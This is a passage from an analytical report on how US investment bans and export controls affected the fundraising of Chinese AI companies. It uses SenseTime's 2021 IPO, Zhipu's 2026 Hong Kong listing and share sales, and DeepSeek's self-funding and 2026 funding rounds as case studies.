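RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, predicted that the loss of American talent could be irreversible and would worsen a shortage of about 250,000 chip specialists. SMIC has since brought advanced chips into mass production, and AMEC has added a new line of machines, so the departures evidently did not stop Chinese chipmaking. They may have delayed it by months or by a year or two, but we cannot tell which from the available evidence.

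### Chip factories and AI laboratories

A chip factory needs enormous sums of money, rare machines and experienced staff, and without any one of these the others can be nearly useless. AI laboratories differ enough from chip factories that the Big Fund's record may be a poor guide to them.

AI laboratories depend less than chipmakers on skills that people can learn only inside a factory. Chinese chipmakers still had to recruit experienced engineers abroad in 2021, but by Arnold's account Chinese universities already had well-regarded AI programmes and Chinese companies employed world-class researchers. An AI researcher can read how another laboratory trained its model and try the method on a small scale within days, whereas an engineer cannot learn from a publication how to halve the defects on a production line. Withdrawing foreign know-how should therefore harm AI laboratories less than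 chip factories.

Money may matter more, however, to an AI laboratory than to a chipmaker like SMIC, which cannot rent an EUV machine abroad the way a laboratory can rent computing time. A laboratory can also pay to run more chips if they are weaker.

The state also had an easier choice to make in chips than it would in AI. TSMC and ASML had already shown what a successful factory or machine looks like, so officials knew what they wanted to copy, and they still lost a lot of money. They would find it harder to tell which of several young AI laboratories will have the best model in two years. The Big Fund has also had more than a decade to produce results, while a laboratory that loses an investor mid-round may need the money within months.

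## SenseTime and Zhipu: raising money after a US blacklisting

A laboratory that needs money within months can try selling shares on the stock market, where many investors can replace one that leaves. Two Chinese AI companies, SenseTime and Zhipu, sold shares in Hong Kong after the United States blacklisted them. SenseTime, known for facial recognition, was about to price its shares in December 2021 when the US Treasury barred Americans from buying them. Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spin-off that sells language models under the name Z.ai, listed in January 2026, a year after the US Commerce Department restricted what American companies could sell to it.

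### Two kinds of blacklist

Treasury put SenseTime on its list of Chinese military-industrial complex companies. Americans may not deal in the publicly traded securities of listed companies, or in derivatives and other products that give exposure to them, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2021). The list does not affect trade in goods. Zhipu is instead on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*. That listing does not by itself stop an American from buying Zhipu's shares or products. 第一财经 reported in *智谱跌超3%* (2026) that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock began to offer Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model and share the revenue in October 2026.

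A laboratory's usable compute is min(B/p, Q), where B is its budget, p is the price of a chip, and Q is the number of chips it can obtain. A securities ban can lower B, while the Entity List lowers Q or raises p. Zhipu never faced a complete ban on American capital, so its fundraising cannot show that a Chinese company can withstand one. It can show whether investors avoid a company whose supplies Washington has restricted.

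The outbound investment rule is stricter about private American investments in blacklisted companies but exempts publicly traded shares, so Zhipu became easier for Americans to invest in once it listed. Listing had the opposite effect for SenseTime, because Treasury's investment blacklist covers publicly traded shares. SenseTime was already on the Entity List, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. to Add SenseTime to Investment Blacklist Ahead of IPO*, so its later record reflects restrictions on both money and supplies.

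### Thirteen days in December

SenseTime planned to sell 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each, to set the price on 10 December 2021 and to start trading a week later. On the same day that the price was due, the US Treasury announced a ban on American investment in the company, citing facial-recognition software that it linked to the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded. It suspended the offering on 13 December and promised to refund its investors, as Lau (2021) reported in *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*. It reopened the offering without American buyers on 20 December, and the shares began trading on 30 December, 13 days late because of the ban.

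SenseTime offered the same number of shares in the same price range, so it raised at least $740 million, but its cornerstone investors changed. These are institutions that commit beforehand to buy a fixed part of the shares, and large Hong Kong offerings often rely on them. Yicai Global's *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors* reports that four overseas funds (Pleiad, WT, Focustar and Hel Ved) and a Chinese one, GF Fund Management, dropped out. Their replacements included an investment company from a Shanghai district, the broker Guotai Junan, a Hong Kong eye-care chain and the culture and tourism company of the city of Taizhou. Reuters' *SenseTime relaunches $767m HK IPO after US investment ban* (2021) reports that cornerstone commitments rose from $450 million to about $511 million, or from 58 to 67 percent of the offering.

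Other investors therefore replaced all of the departing cornerstone investors' money and added about $60 million, so *s* in the formula for lost money was above 1 for the cornerstone group and about 1 for the offering as a whole.

Most of the nine cornerstone investors in SenseTime's relaunched offering had ties to the Chinese state. The largest, the state-owned Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund, took $200 million, according to China Daily (2021). Verdict credits state-backed buyers with reviving the offering, but S&P Global (2021) lists the Reform Fund as a cornerstone investor in the first attempt too. At least part of the state's money was therefore there before the ban and did not replace investors who left because of it.

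The unchanged price range suggests that the ban cost SenseTime little, though state-backed buyers may accept a price for policy reasons. After the cornerstone investors committed, SenseTime had to find ordinary buyers for only about $255 million of shares. The ban also seems to have driven away non-American investors. The four overseas funds may have had American clients, or they may not have wanted shares they could not later sell to Americans.

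SenseTime said in its filing that the lack of American investors could make its shares harder to trade and make it harder for the company to raise capital in future, according to Reuters' *SenseTime relaunches $767m Hong Kong IPO* (2021).

### SenseTime's long decline

At the top of its IPO price range, SenseTime was worth HK$132.8 billion, according to Lee, Yiu and Sito's *SenseTime relaunches Hong Kong IPO, lining up nine cornerstone investors*. By late August 2026, its shares had fallen to HK$1.42, more than 60 percent below the offering price, and the company was worth HK$60.4 billion, according to 钛媒体's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？*. It cut its staff from 6,113 at the end of 2021 to 2,472 at the end of 2025.

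The ban is only one possible cause, because demand for SenseTime's surveillance products fell in the same years. Vision AI, which includes facial recognition, now brings in 17 percent of the company's revenue. Weak sales of surveillance software are hard to blame on the ban, because it restricted investors rather than customers, and SenseTime said at the time that the blacklisting placed no restrictions on its operations. The ban's effect should appear in how much capital SenseTime could raise and at what price.

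In June 2026 SenseTime still held 9.9 billion yuan in cash and another 3.1 billion in deposits. Its financing in the first half of the year had brought in 3.7 billion, largely from new shares and from investors in funds it manages. But selling shares at a low price dilutes existing owners more. Raising the same sum takes 2.7 times as many shares at HK$1.42 as at HK$3.85. SenseTime has about 42.5 billion shares, based on its market value and share price, compared with 33.3 billion at the listing.

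It is unclear how much of the low price is due to the ban. 钛媒体 compares SenseTime with MiniMax, another AI company listed in Hong Kong. In the first half of 2026, SenseTime had 3.5 times MiniMax's revenue and more than twice its gross margin, but only about 60 percent of its market value. But MiniMax's revenue had grown by 283 percent, compared with 23 percent for SenseTime. The loss of American buyers may add to SenseTime's discount, but the difference in growth alone could explain a gap this large.

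SenseTime has moved into generative AI, which now makes up about 80 percent of its revenue. In its half-year results, SenseTime (2026) reported its first net profit since listing, about 620 million yuan. Most of that came from gains on investments and the sale of subsidiaries, and without such items the company still lost about 390 million yuan. In a November update, SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of 3.79 billion yuan for the first nine months, up 30.4 percent, and said its newest image model ranked behind only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 series on DesignArena, a public leaderboard.

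The company evidently still does competitive work in some areas, but it is much smaller than it was. Its research spending fell by 17 percent in the first half of 2026, mainly because of lower staff costs. It had cash, so years of losses and a shrinking old business explain the cuts better than a lack of American investors does. But if Americans had been free to buy its shares, a higher share price might have let it keep more researchers through the transition.

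### Zhipu's year between blacklist and listing

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. It justified the listing in the Federal Register by saying that the companies advance China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

By then, Chinese start-ups were getting little foreign money anyway. In the first eight months of 2025 they raised $6.6 billion from abroad, just over 10 percent of their total funding, according to Nikkei Asia's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*. Zhipu's shareholders included Alibaba and funds backed by the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai. City funds usually demand that companies invest locally, but there is no public sign that such demands slowed Zhipu's research.

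Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025, according to a timeline by Caixin Global (2026). It spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, over 70 percent of it on computing services. A shortage of either money or chips would therefore mainly limit Zhipu's computing power.

Zhipu began preparing to list in Shanghai in April 2025. By mid-December it had still not heard back from China's securities regulator, so it turned to Hong Kong, where its shares began trading on 8 January 2026. Zhipu had waited eight months for Beijing, far longer than Washington had delayed SenseTime. Nothing suggests that the Entity List contributed to the wait.

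Hong Kong suited Zhipu because Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules lets technology companies list while making heavy losses. Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.20 and raised about HK$4.35 billion ($560 million), including over HK$2.98 billion from 11 cornerstone investors, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). These investors included the insurer Taikang, the asset manager Shanghai Gaoyi and GF Fund Management, the Chinese firm that had dropped out of SenseTime's offering four years earlier.

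| | SenseTime | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| US list | Treasury's securities ban, December 2021 | Entity List, January 2025 |
| Delay to the listing | 13 days | None known from the US list, 8 months in Shanghai |
| Raised at listing | At least $740 million | About $560 million |
| Share taken by cornerstones | 67 percent | Nearly 70 percent |
| Later share price | HK$1.42 (August 2026), offered at HK$3.85 or more | HK$350.40 (November 2026), offered at HK$116.20 |

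Cornerstone investors took an even larger part of Zhipu's offering than of SenseTime's, although Zhipu faced no securities ban, so a high cornerstone share doesn't prove that a company needed rescuing. The Hong Kong public also ordered more than 1,100 times the shares available to them, and international investors ordered about 15 times theirs, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*.

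A stock market listing can also replace some of the credibility that a well-known American investor gives a company. Kam (2026) argues in *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"* that going public signals official and investor confidence, helps Chinese start-ups win large customers and opens the way to government contracts.

### Zhipu's $9.6 billion

In June 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It ranked second on Code Arena's list for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). A subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. On 22 June Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion, up from HK$57.5 billion on its first day of trading.

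The company used its high share price to raise much more money. In July it sold new shares to selected investors (a placement) at HK$1,588 each (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). In September it sold more at HK$714, along with convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares at a fixed price. The September sale came days after a US advisory named the company (Dina, 2026, *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*).

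| Date in 2026 | What Zhipu sold | Price per share | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 37.4 million shares | HK$116.20 | $0.56 billion |
| July | 19.8 million shares | HK$1,588 | $4 billion |
| September | 22 million shares | HK$714 | $2 billion |
| September | Convertible bonds | HK$892.50 on conversion | $3 billion |

Altogether Zhipu raised about $9.6 billion in nine months in exchange for 16 percent of its shares and interest-free debt. This was very cheap funding for Zhipu, but many of the buyers have so far lost heavily. On 27 November the shares stood at HK$350.40, even after rising almost 20 percent that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026). Those who bought in July had lost 78 percent. The company's monthly filing, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 487.6 million shares, so Zhipu was worth about HK$171 billion at that price, still three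 times its value at the listing.

The bonds carry the most serious condition. Investors will want to convert them into shares at HK$892.50 only if the share price rises to more than two and a half times its November level. Otherwise Zhipu has to repay about 20 billion yuan when the bonds mature in September 2027. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was 954 million yuan, five times the figure a year earlier, and it lost 2.07 billion, according to 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026). For the company, the bonds work much like a redemption clause, since investors get their money back if the shares disappoint, though here the founders do not seem to be personally liable. Zhipu can repay the bonds with the money it raised in July, but then it cannot spend that money on computing.

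Dina reports that Zhipu has built a data centre with Chinese chips and no Nvidia ones, and that expanding this way is expensive. The company has not said how much of the September money it will spend on computing. Huawei's chip output depends on scarce memory, so if Zhipu buys from Huawei, it will partly be outbidding other Chinese laboratories, which helps Zhipu more than China. The Entity List has not stopped Zhipu from building strong models. With free access to Nvidia's chips, those models might have been better or come sooner, but we cannot work out by how much from the rankings or the share price.

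### Whether foreign money still arrived

Chinese companies can raise foreign as well as Chinese capital in Hong Kong, because foreigners can buy shares there freely. Companies can convert the proceeds into US dollars, which a laboratory can use to rent computing time abroad. In 2025, 114 companies raised $36.5 billion through new listings on the exchange, more than three times the 2024 figure, according to LexisNexis.

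SenseTime had American shareholders before it listed, including Fidelity, Qualcomm and the private equity firm Silver Lake. The ban did not allow anyone to recover the money they had already paid the company for new shares. SenseTime excluded Americans from the offering itself but maintained that they could still legally buy and trade its class B shares, as Lung and Li (2021) reported in *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*. This argument probably rests on a difference in names. Treasury had blacklisted SenseTime Group Limited, according to another note by Thompson Hine (2021), while the listed company is SenseTime Group Inc. Cautious American institutions would have been unlikely to rely on that difference.

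Foreign money very probably reached Zhipu, but how much of it, if any, was American is unknown. Mainland Chinese institutions can also buy in the international part of a Hong Kong offering, so strong demand there does not prove that foreigners bought. Zhipu and its underwriters both hired advisers on US law. They would need that advice to sell to Americans, but they might also want it to avoid breaking American rules. 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reports that the September shares went to at least six independent buyers and that the bonds trade in Vienna, but it does not name the buyers.

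Americans who bought existing Zhipu shares may also have helped the company considerably, by supporting the price of its new ones. Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion in July by selling 19.8 million new shares, which would have raised only HK$2.3 billion at the January price. American buying can have caused only part of that rise in price, but the example strengthens Scissors's case against exempting publicly traded shares. A young company that sells new shares repeatedly during a boom can gain more from this indirect support than any venture fund would have invested.

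### Companies too weak to list

Both companies were strong enough to attract large investors, so they are a poor sample of what happens after a blacklisting. A start-up with 30 employees could not have found a state fund to invest $200 million within a week. If it had lost its American investor and closed, it might never have made the news. Since total funding for Chinese start-ups fell after 2021, some companies must have failed to raise the money they needed.

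The bias could be large. Suppose ten companies each lose $10 million of American money. Three of them list in Hong Kong and replace all of it, while the other seven replace half. Anyone who looked only at the listed companies would find an *s* of 1, but *s* for the whole group is 0.65.

Six days after blacklisting SenseTime, Treasury added eight other Chinese technology companies, including SenseTime's rivals Megvii and CloudWalk, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021). CloudWalk and SenseTime are the only two of the four computer-vision companies once known in China as the "AI dragons" to have gone public, CloudWalk after it was blacklisted. Megvii remains private, though the ban may have little to do with that, because weak demand for surveillance products hurt all four companies. The chip designer Biren, which is on the Entity List like Zhipu, sold shares in Hong Kong days before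 Zhipu did.

A fairer test would follow all nine companies that Treasury blacklisted that December and compare them with similar companies it left alone. That would still miss start-ups too small for Washington to notice, which lost their investors when American funds generally pulled back. Their failure would matter to Chinese AI if one of them would otherwise have become a leading laboratory, which nobody can observe. But engineers from a failed start-up can join Zhipu or Alibaba, so China may lose many small companies without losing nearly as much of its ability to build models.

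## DeepSeek: from self-funding to outside investors

Critics of capital restrictions often point to DeepSeek, which had no outside investors until June 2026. The Hangzhou laboratory released two open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, that came close to the best American ones. The outbound investment rule took effect between the two releases, but DeepSeek had no American investors to lose. Its history therefore shows how far a Chinese laboratory got without American backers, and where it found money when its founder's own was no longer enough, but not what happens to a laboratory that loses American backers.

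### A hedge fund as the only investor

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money in finance. High-Flyer, the hedge fund he started with university friends in 2015, uses machine learning to decide which Chinese shares to buy and sell. At its peak in 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan. Most of the profit on that money belonged to the clients, but a fund manager's fees can pay for a lot of research. For example, a manager with 60 billion yuan that charges 1 percent a year and keeps a fifth of the profits would earn 2.4 billion yuan, or about $340 million, if its funds gained 15 percent. If they gained nothing, it would earn only 0.6 billion, so a laboratory funded by these fees depends on the stock market.

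High-Flyer was buying AI chips long before it planned a language model. Liang described the purchases in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a May interview with 暗涌Waves. The fund began with one graphics chip and had about 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and later 10,000. In 2021 it spent about 1 billion yuan on its second computing cluster, which used Nvidia's A100 chip. Washington barred exports of the A100 to China in the autumn of 2022. By 暗涌Waves' count, no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 such chips, and all of them except High-Flyer were big technology companies.

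The timing of these purchases mattered more than the amount spent. A new Chinese laboratory that received 1 billion yuan from an investor in 2023 could not have bought 10,000 A100s from Nvidia, which could no longer ship them to China. For V3, DeepSeek used a later chip, the H800, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first export controls and could sell in China until October 2023.

High-Flyer also supplied people. Many of its original team already worked on AI, Liang said, and DeepSeek began as a separate company because its models had nothing to do with finance. According to Chinese company records, Liang held about 84 percent of DeepSeek before its first outside funding round. He also controlled High-Flyer, so no other shareholder could demand a product, a stock market listing or their money back.

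### What Liang said about money

Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that Liang had given only two media interviews as of January 2025, both to the Chinese outlet Waves. In the second, from July 2024 and translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon, and that money had never been the problem, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. Critics of capital restrictions often quote this remark.

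Liang had sounded less comfortable about funding a year earlier, in 2023. When the interviewer suggested that a company needed two or three hundred million dollars just to take part in the race, he answered that he was talking to several possible funders. Many venture investors had doubts about funding research because they had to sell their shares eventually and wanted a product they could market soon, while DeepSeek meant to put research first. Liang could fall back on High-Flyer's research budget and, if necessary, on the several hundred million yuan the firm gave to charity each year.

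So Liang and venture investors were avoiding each other in 2023. Venture money for Chinese AI was scarce that year, and it was hard to persuade investors to fund a laboratory that had no product and did not want to make one soon. Without High-Flyer, DeepSeek might have trained V3 much later or not at all. More American venture money in China might have helped a little, since dollar funds had been more willing to wait than yuan funds, but American funds also have to sell their shares eventually.

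In his 2024 remark, Liang said fairly clearly that DeepSeek could afford more chips than it could get, which makes Q the binding constraint in the formula for usable compute, min(B/p, Q). He had little reason to understate his need for money, though a founder who cannot buy the chips he wants may well exaggerate their importance. In the same interview, he estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign laboratories to get the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. That inefficiency makes a chip shortage more damaging. V3, released five months later, used its chips far more efficiently than most models of its size.

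### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many readers took the figure for the price of building the model.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
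| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in about 57 days. The calculation is sound, but it covers only a single successful run. DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of running the model for users.

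DeepSeek also did not rent its chips by the hour. If an H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips cost about $61 million, not including networking equipment or a building. The company can use the chips again for its next model, so an accountant would charge only part of that sum to V3. But somebody had to pay the full sum in advance, and that is the relevant figure for judging whether a laboratory needs investors.

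*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites experts who put DeepSeek's true computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. The research firm SemiAnalysis, probably among those experts, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on chips and that the full price of the servers was about $1.6 billion. These are outsiders' estimates of a very secretive company and could be off by a factor of two, but the published figure is probably still around 1 percent of what DeepSeek had spent on computing, or less.

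Half a billion dollars is about the size of a large venture round, though less than Moonshot AI or Baichuan raised in a single round in 2024. DeepSeek was efficient but still needed a lot of capital, which Liang's hedge fund supplied in place of venture investors.

V3's efficiency also has a legal consequence that supporters of the outbound rule may find awkward. A common approximation for the operations needed to train a model is

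operations = 6 × parameters in use × tokens.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which is a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 at which the 2025 rule bans investment. Unless the model was meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, an American fund could have bought shares in DeepSeek and would only have had to report the deal to Treasury. The ban proposed in October 2026 has no computing threshold.

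### Where the know-how came from

Since DeepSeek had no American investors, it also lacked the advice, introductions and standing that they bring. It could still have depended on American know-how through its staff. Zegart and Johnston tested this by tracing the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers, published between January 2024 and February 2025. They looked up each author's institutions in OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research publications, and found usable records for 201 of the 223 authors.

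| Career so far | Authors | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Only at Chinese institutions | 111 | 55 percent |
| At some point at an American institution | 49 | 24 percent |
| Abroad, but never in the United States | 41 | 20 percent |

Of the 49 authors with American ties, 31 had spent one year in the United States, nine had spent two to four years and nine had spent five or more. These 49 were also more accomplished, with a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all the authors. Counting authors therefore understates how much DeepSeek benefited from American universities, though talented students are also more likely to go abroad, so the universities may not have made them better researchers.

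The catalogue sorts publications by author, and Chinese names written in Latin letters are easy to confuse. It lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, and Liang as having moved back and forth between China and the United States several times. These are very likely mix-ups with other people of the same name. Such mistakes mostly add foreign ties that do not exist, so the share of authors who never left China may be higher than 55 percent. The catalogue can also miss real foreign ties, since someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing anything would not show up as having been there.

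In July 2024, Liang said that nobody on the team behind V2, the model before V3, had come back from abroad. V2's paper is one of the five in the study, so his claim contradicts the catalogue. He may have exaggerated, since he was arguing at the time that China could train its own researchers. Either way, DeepSeek could draw on many capable people trained at Chinese universities, which fits Arnold's view of Chinese AI talent in 2021.

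The study does not cover investors' advice, and DeepSeek is a weak test of whether young companies need it, because Liang had run High-Flyer for eight years before he founded the laboratory. He had hired engineers, built computing clusters and dealt with regulators. By contrast, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, whom Lip-Bu Tan advised, had never led a company before. A researcher who leaves a university at 28 to start a laboratory might benefit much more from an experienced investor than Liang would have.

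DeepSeek did get a lot from the United States, but through routes other than investment. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. DeepSeek's first language model largely followed the design of Llama, which Meta had released for others to download. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also used Nvidia's chips and much of Nvidia's software for running them. Restrictions on investors affect none of this, and export controls affect only the chips.

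Of these contributions, DeepSeek has found the chips hardest to replace. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long this delayed the model, but outside investment could not have prevented the delay.

### Why DeepSeek took outside money

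In the spring of 2026 Liang changed course and began to look for investors. DeepSeek wanted to pay for more computing capacity and improve employee benefits, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). (The $67 billion is in Singapore dollars.) Competitors, including ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi, had begun to hire away its researchers, according to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026). These losses were serious for a company with about 300 employees. In September DeepSeek said it would hire 150 more.

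Outside investors help DeepSeek keep staff by setting a price for its shares, which the founder's money cannot do. While Liang owned most of the company and nobody else could buy in, researchers with shares could not easily tell what the shares were worth. Once Tencent pays a known price, they can compare their shares with a salary offer from ByteDance. This is similar to the certification effect, except that the people to be convinced are current employees.

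DeepSeek plans to add about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). The 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have drawn perhaps 3 megawatts with their cooling, about 0.3 percent as much. Much of the new capacity would presumably serve users rather than train models, but DeepSeek has to pay for it either way.

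The first round closed in June 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan, or some $7 billion. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) gives the contributions:

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| The battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith, IDG Capital | 3 each |
| Loyal Valley Capital, Shixiang Capital | 1.5 each |
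| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 |

Liang was the largest investor in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, so outsiders supplied only about 31 billion yuan ($4.6 billion). Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that people had expected the Big Fund to lead the round. The national AI fund put in less than 2 percent. The money came mainly from Liang, two large companies and private investors, even though state funds matter a great deal to Chinese venture capital as a whole.

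None of the investors in the table is American, but American venture capital strongly influenced some of them. Monolith's founder, Cao Xi, was a partner at Sequoia China, and IDG Capital grew out of the Chinese venture business of an American publisher. Both firms manage dollar funds, so some foreign money may have reached DeepSeek through them, within the limits the outbound rule sets for American limited partners.

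The price is less certain than the investors' names because DeepSeek has never announced the round. Jiang's source put the company's value after the investment at about 400 billion yuan. The best public evidence comes from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had put 40 million yuan into a Monolith fund. Korrun told the stock exchange that the fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, which implies a value of 351 billion yuan. AsiaOne cautions that Korrun's filing leaves unclear whether the fund bought new or existing shares. At either value, the outside investors got only about 8 or 9 percent of the company for their 31 billion yuan.

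They also accepted Liang's terms on research. At an online meeting in May, he told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Venture investors had declined to back nearly the same plan in 2023.

### A second round within weeks

DeepSeek started on its next funding round in mid-July, less than a month after the first one closed. It sought as much as 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion. Then a transcript of remarks that Liang had supposedly made to investors spread online. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that, in the transcript, he put China six to 18 months behind the United States in AI, mainly because it lacked computing power rather than talent.

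Nobody has publicly confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended the round in late July, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments to investors. He probably did say something of the kind, but a distorted version could have annoyed him just as much. His July 2024 interview is better evidence of his views on chips.

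Even if the transcript is genuine, it does not show whether DeepSeek was short of computing power because it lacked money or because it lacked chips. According to Chinese press reports, the transcript also covers the reliance on Nvidia, which suggests a shortage of chips. But Liang would have made these remarks while raising billions to buy more computing power, so he evidently believed money could get him some of what he lacked.

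After a short pause, the talks had resumed by 5 August, according to a Caijing report summarised in 鉅亨網's *#梁文鋒 新聞*, and DeepSeek wanted signatures by the end of the month. It missed that date, which China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026) attributes to investors who hesitated over the valuation. Yet enough others wanted to invest that DeepSeek considered doubling the round to 100 billion yuan and could be selective. It turned away private funds that held individuals' money and gave preference to government and corporate funds.

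DeepSeek had completed the round by 22 October, raising $15 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Company records updated in November confirm who took part. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the new investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a joint partnership. Tencent and three funds backed by CATL were the largest investors, with about 9.6 percent of the round each. China Mobile and an arm of the broker Citic Securities, both state-controlled, took about 7.7 percent each.

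The records do not include the amount raised. Earlier reports put it at 105.5 billion yuan, which would value the company at about 615.5 billion yuan after the round. If that is right, China Mobile and the Citic company together invested about 16 billion yuan, many times what the national AI fund had contributed in June. State money therefore played a larger part the second time, through state-controlled companies that have their own business reasons to be close to a leading laboratory.

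If Liang started with 84 percent, he still owns a little under two thirds of DeepSeek after both rounds, not counting any shares the company has set aside for staff. A founder's stake that large is unusual in a company that has raised over 150 billion yuan in half a year. It is not known whether the investors have redemption clauses, but few founders would be better placed to refuse them.

Some of the new shareholders can offer more than money. 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, argues that Liang cared more about the mix of shareholders than about getting the highest price. The new shareholders include chip, power and computing companies, and others that could use DeepSeek's models. The chip designer GigaDevice invested, and press reports also name a fund linked to SMIC. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres. An American venture firm could have introduced DeepSeek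 to customers in California, but a Hangzhou laboratory short of computing power may have more use for a shareholder that can find it data-centre space.

DeepSeek is also preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, which specialises in technology companies. In September Citic Securities was examining its books, but the two had not signed the agreement for the formal preparation that Chinese rules require. That month DeepSeek hired a former partner of the investment firm Hillhouse as its finance chief. It planned to apply by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. No application had become public by early December, and Zhipu's eight-month wait in Shanghai suggests the date could slip.

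As with Zhipu, a listing could make it easier for Americans to own part of DeepSeek, since foreigners can buy many Shanghai shares through a trading link with Hong Kong.

### How far the case carries

DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory can reach the front rank without American investors, but it is much weaker evidence about what most laboratories can do. Liang had a profitable hedge fund, 10,000 advanced chips from before the export controls and the wish to spend both on research. He may have been the only founder in China with all three. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could also fund laboratories from their own profits, but a start-up without such a parent had to raise money from investors.

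The case is also a poor guide to how much capital will matter from now on. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in its two rounds, roughly 14 times SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of all the servers it could use in early 2025. High-Flyer could hardly have paid that from its fees. Even the hypothetical fund manager, at $340 million a year, would need nearly 70 years to earn it. Supporters of the outbound rule could argue that DeepSeek became famous when AI development was cheaper, and that the next founder like Liang will need investors from the start.

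DeepSeek found all the money it wanted in China. Within seven months of opening its first round, it had raised over 150 billion yuan, and in the autumn it had to decide which investors to turn away. American funds would surely have liked to invest too, but they would mostly have replaced Chinese investors or driven up the price. If their bids had increased the valuation before the second round from 510 to 600 billion yuan, DeepSeek could have raised the same 105.5 billion by selling about 15 percent of its shares instead of 17. Liang and the earlier investors would have been somewhat richer, but the laboratory would have had the same amount to spend.

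This reply holds for a laboratory that is already famous. In 2023, Liang had the same aims but could not interest venture investors in them. An unproven laboratory then needed a patron, and Liang was able to fund his own. By 2026, he had V3 and R1 to show investors, AI was attracting investors everywhere, and Chinese capital was available to him.

DeepSeek may also have made it harder for others to raise money. Its second round equals about a quarter of what Chinese companies raised from venture and private equity investors in the third quarter of 2026. Tencent and CATL can probably afford to back several laboratories, but a smaller fund that has put 3 billion yuan into DeepSeek has less left for other start-ups.

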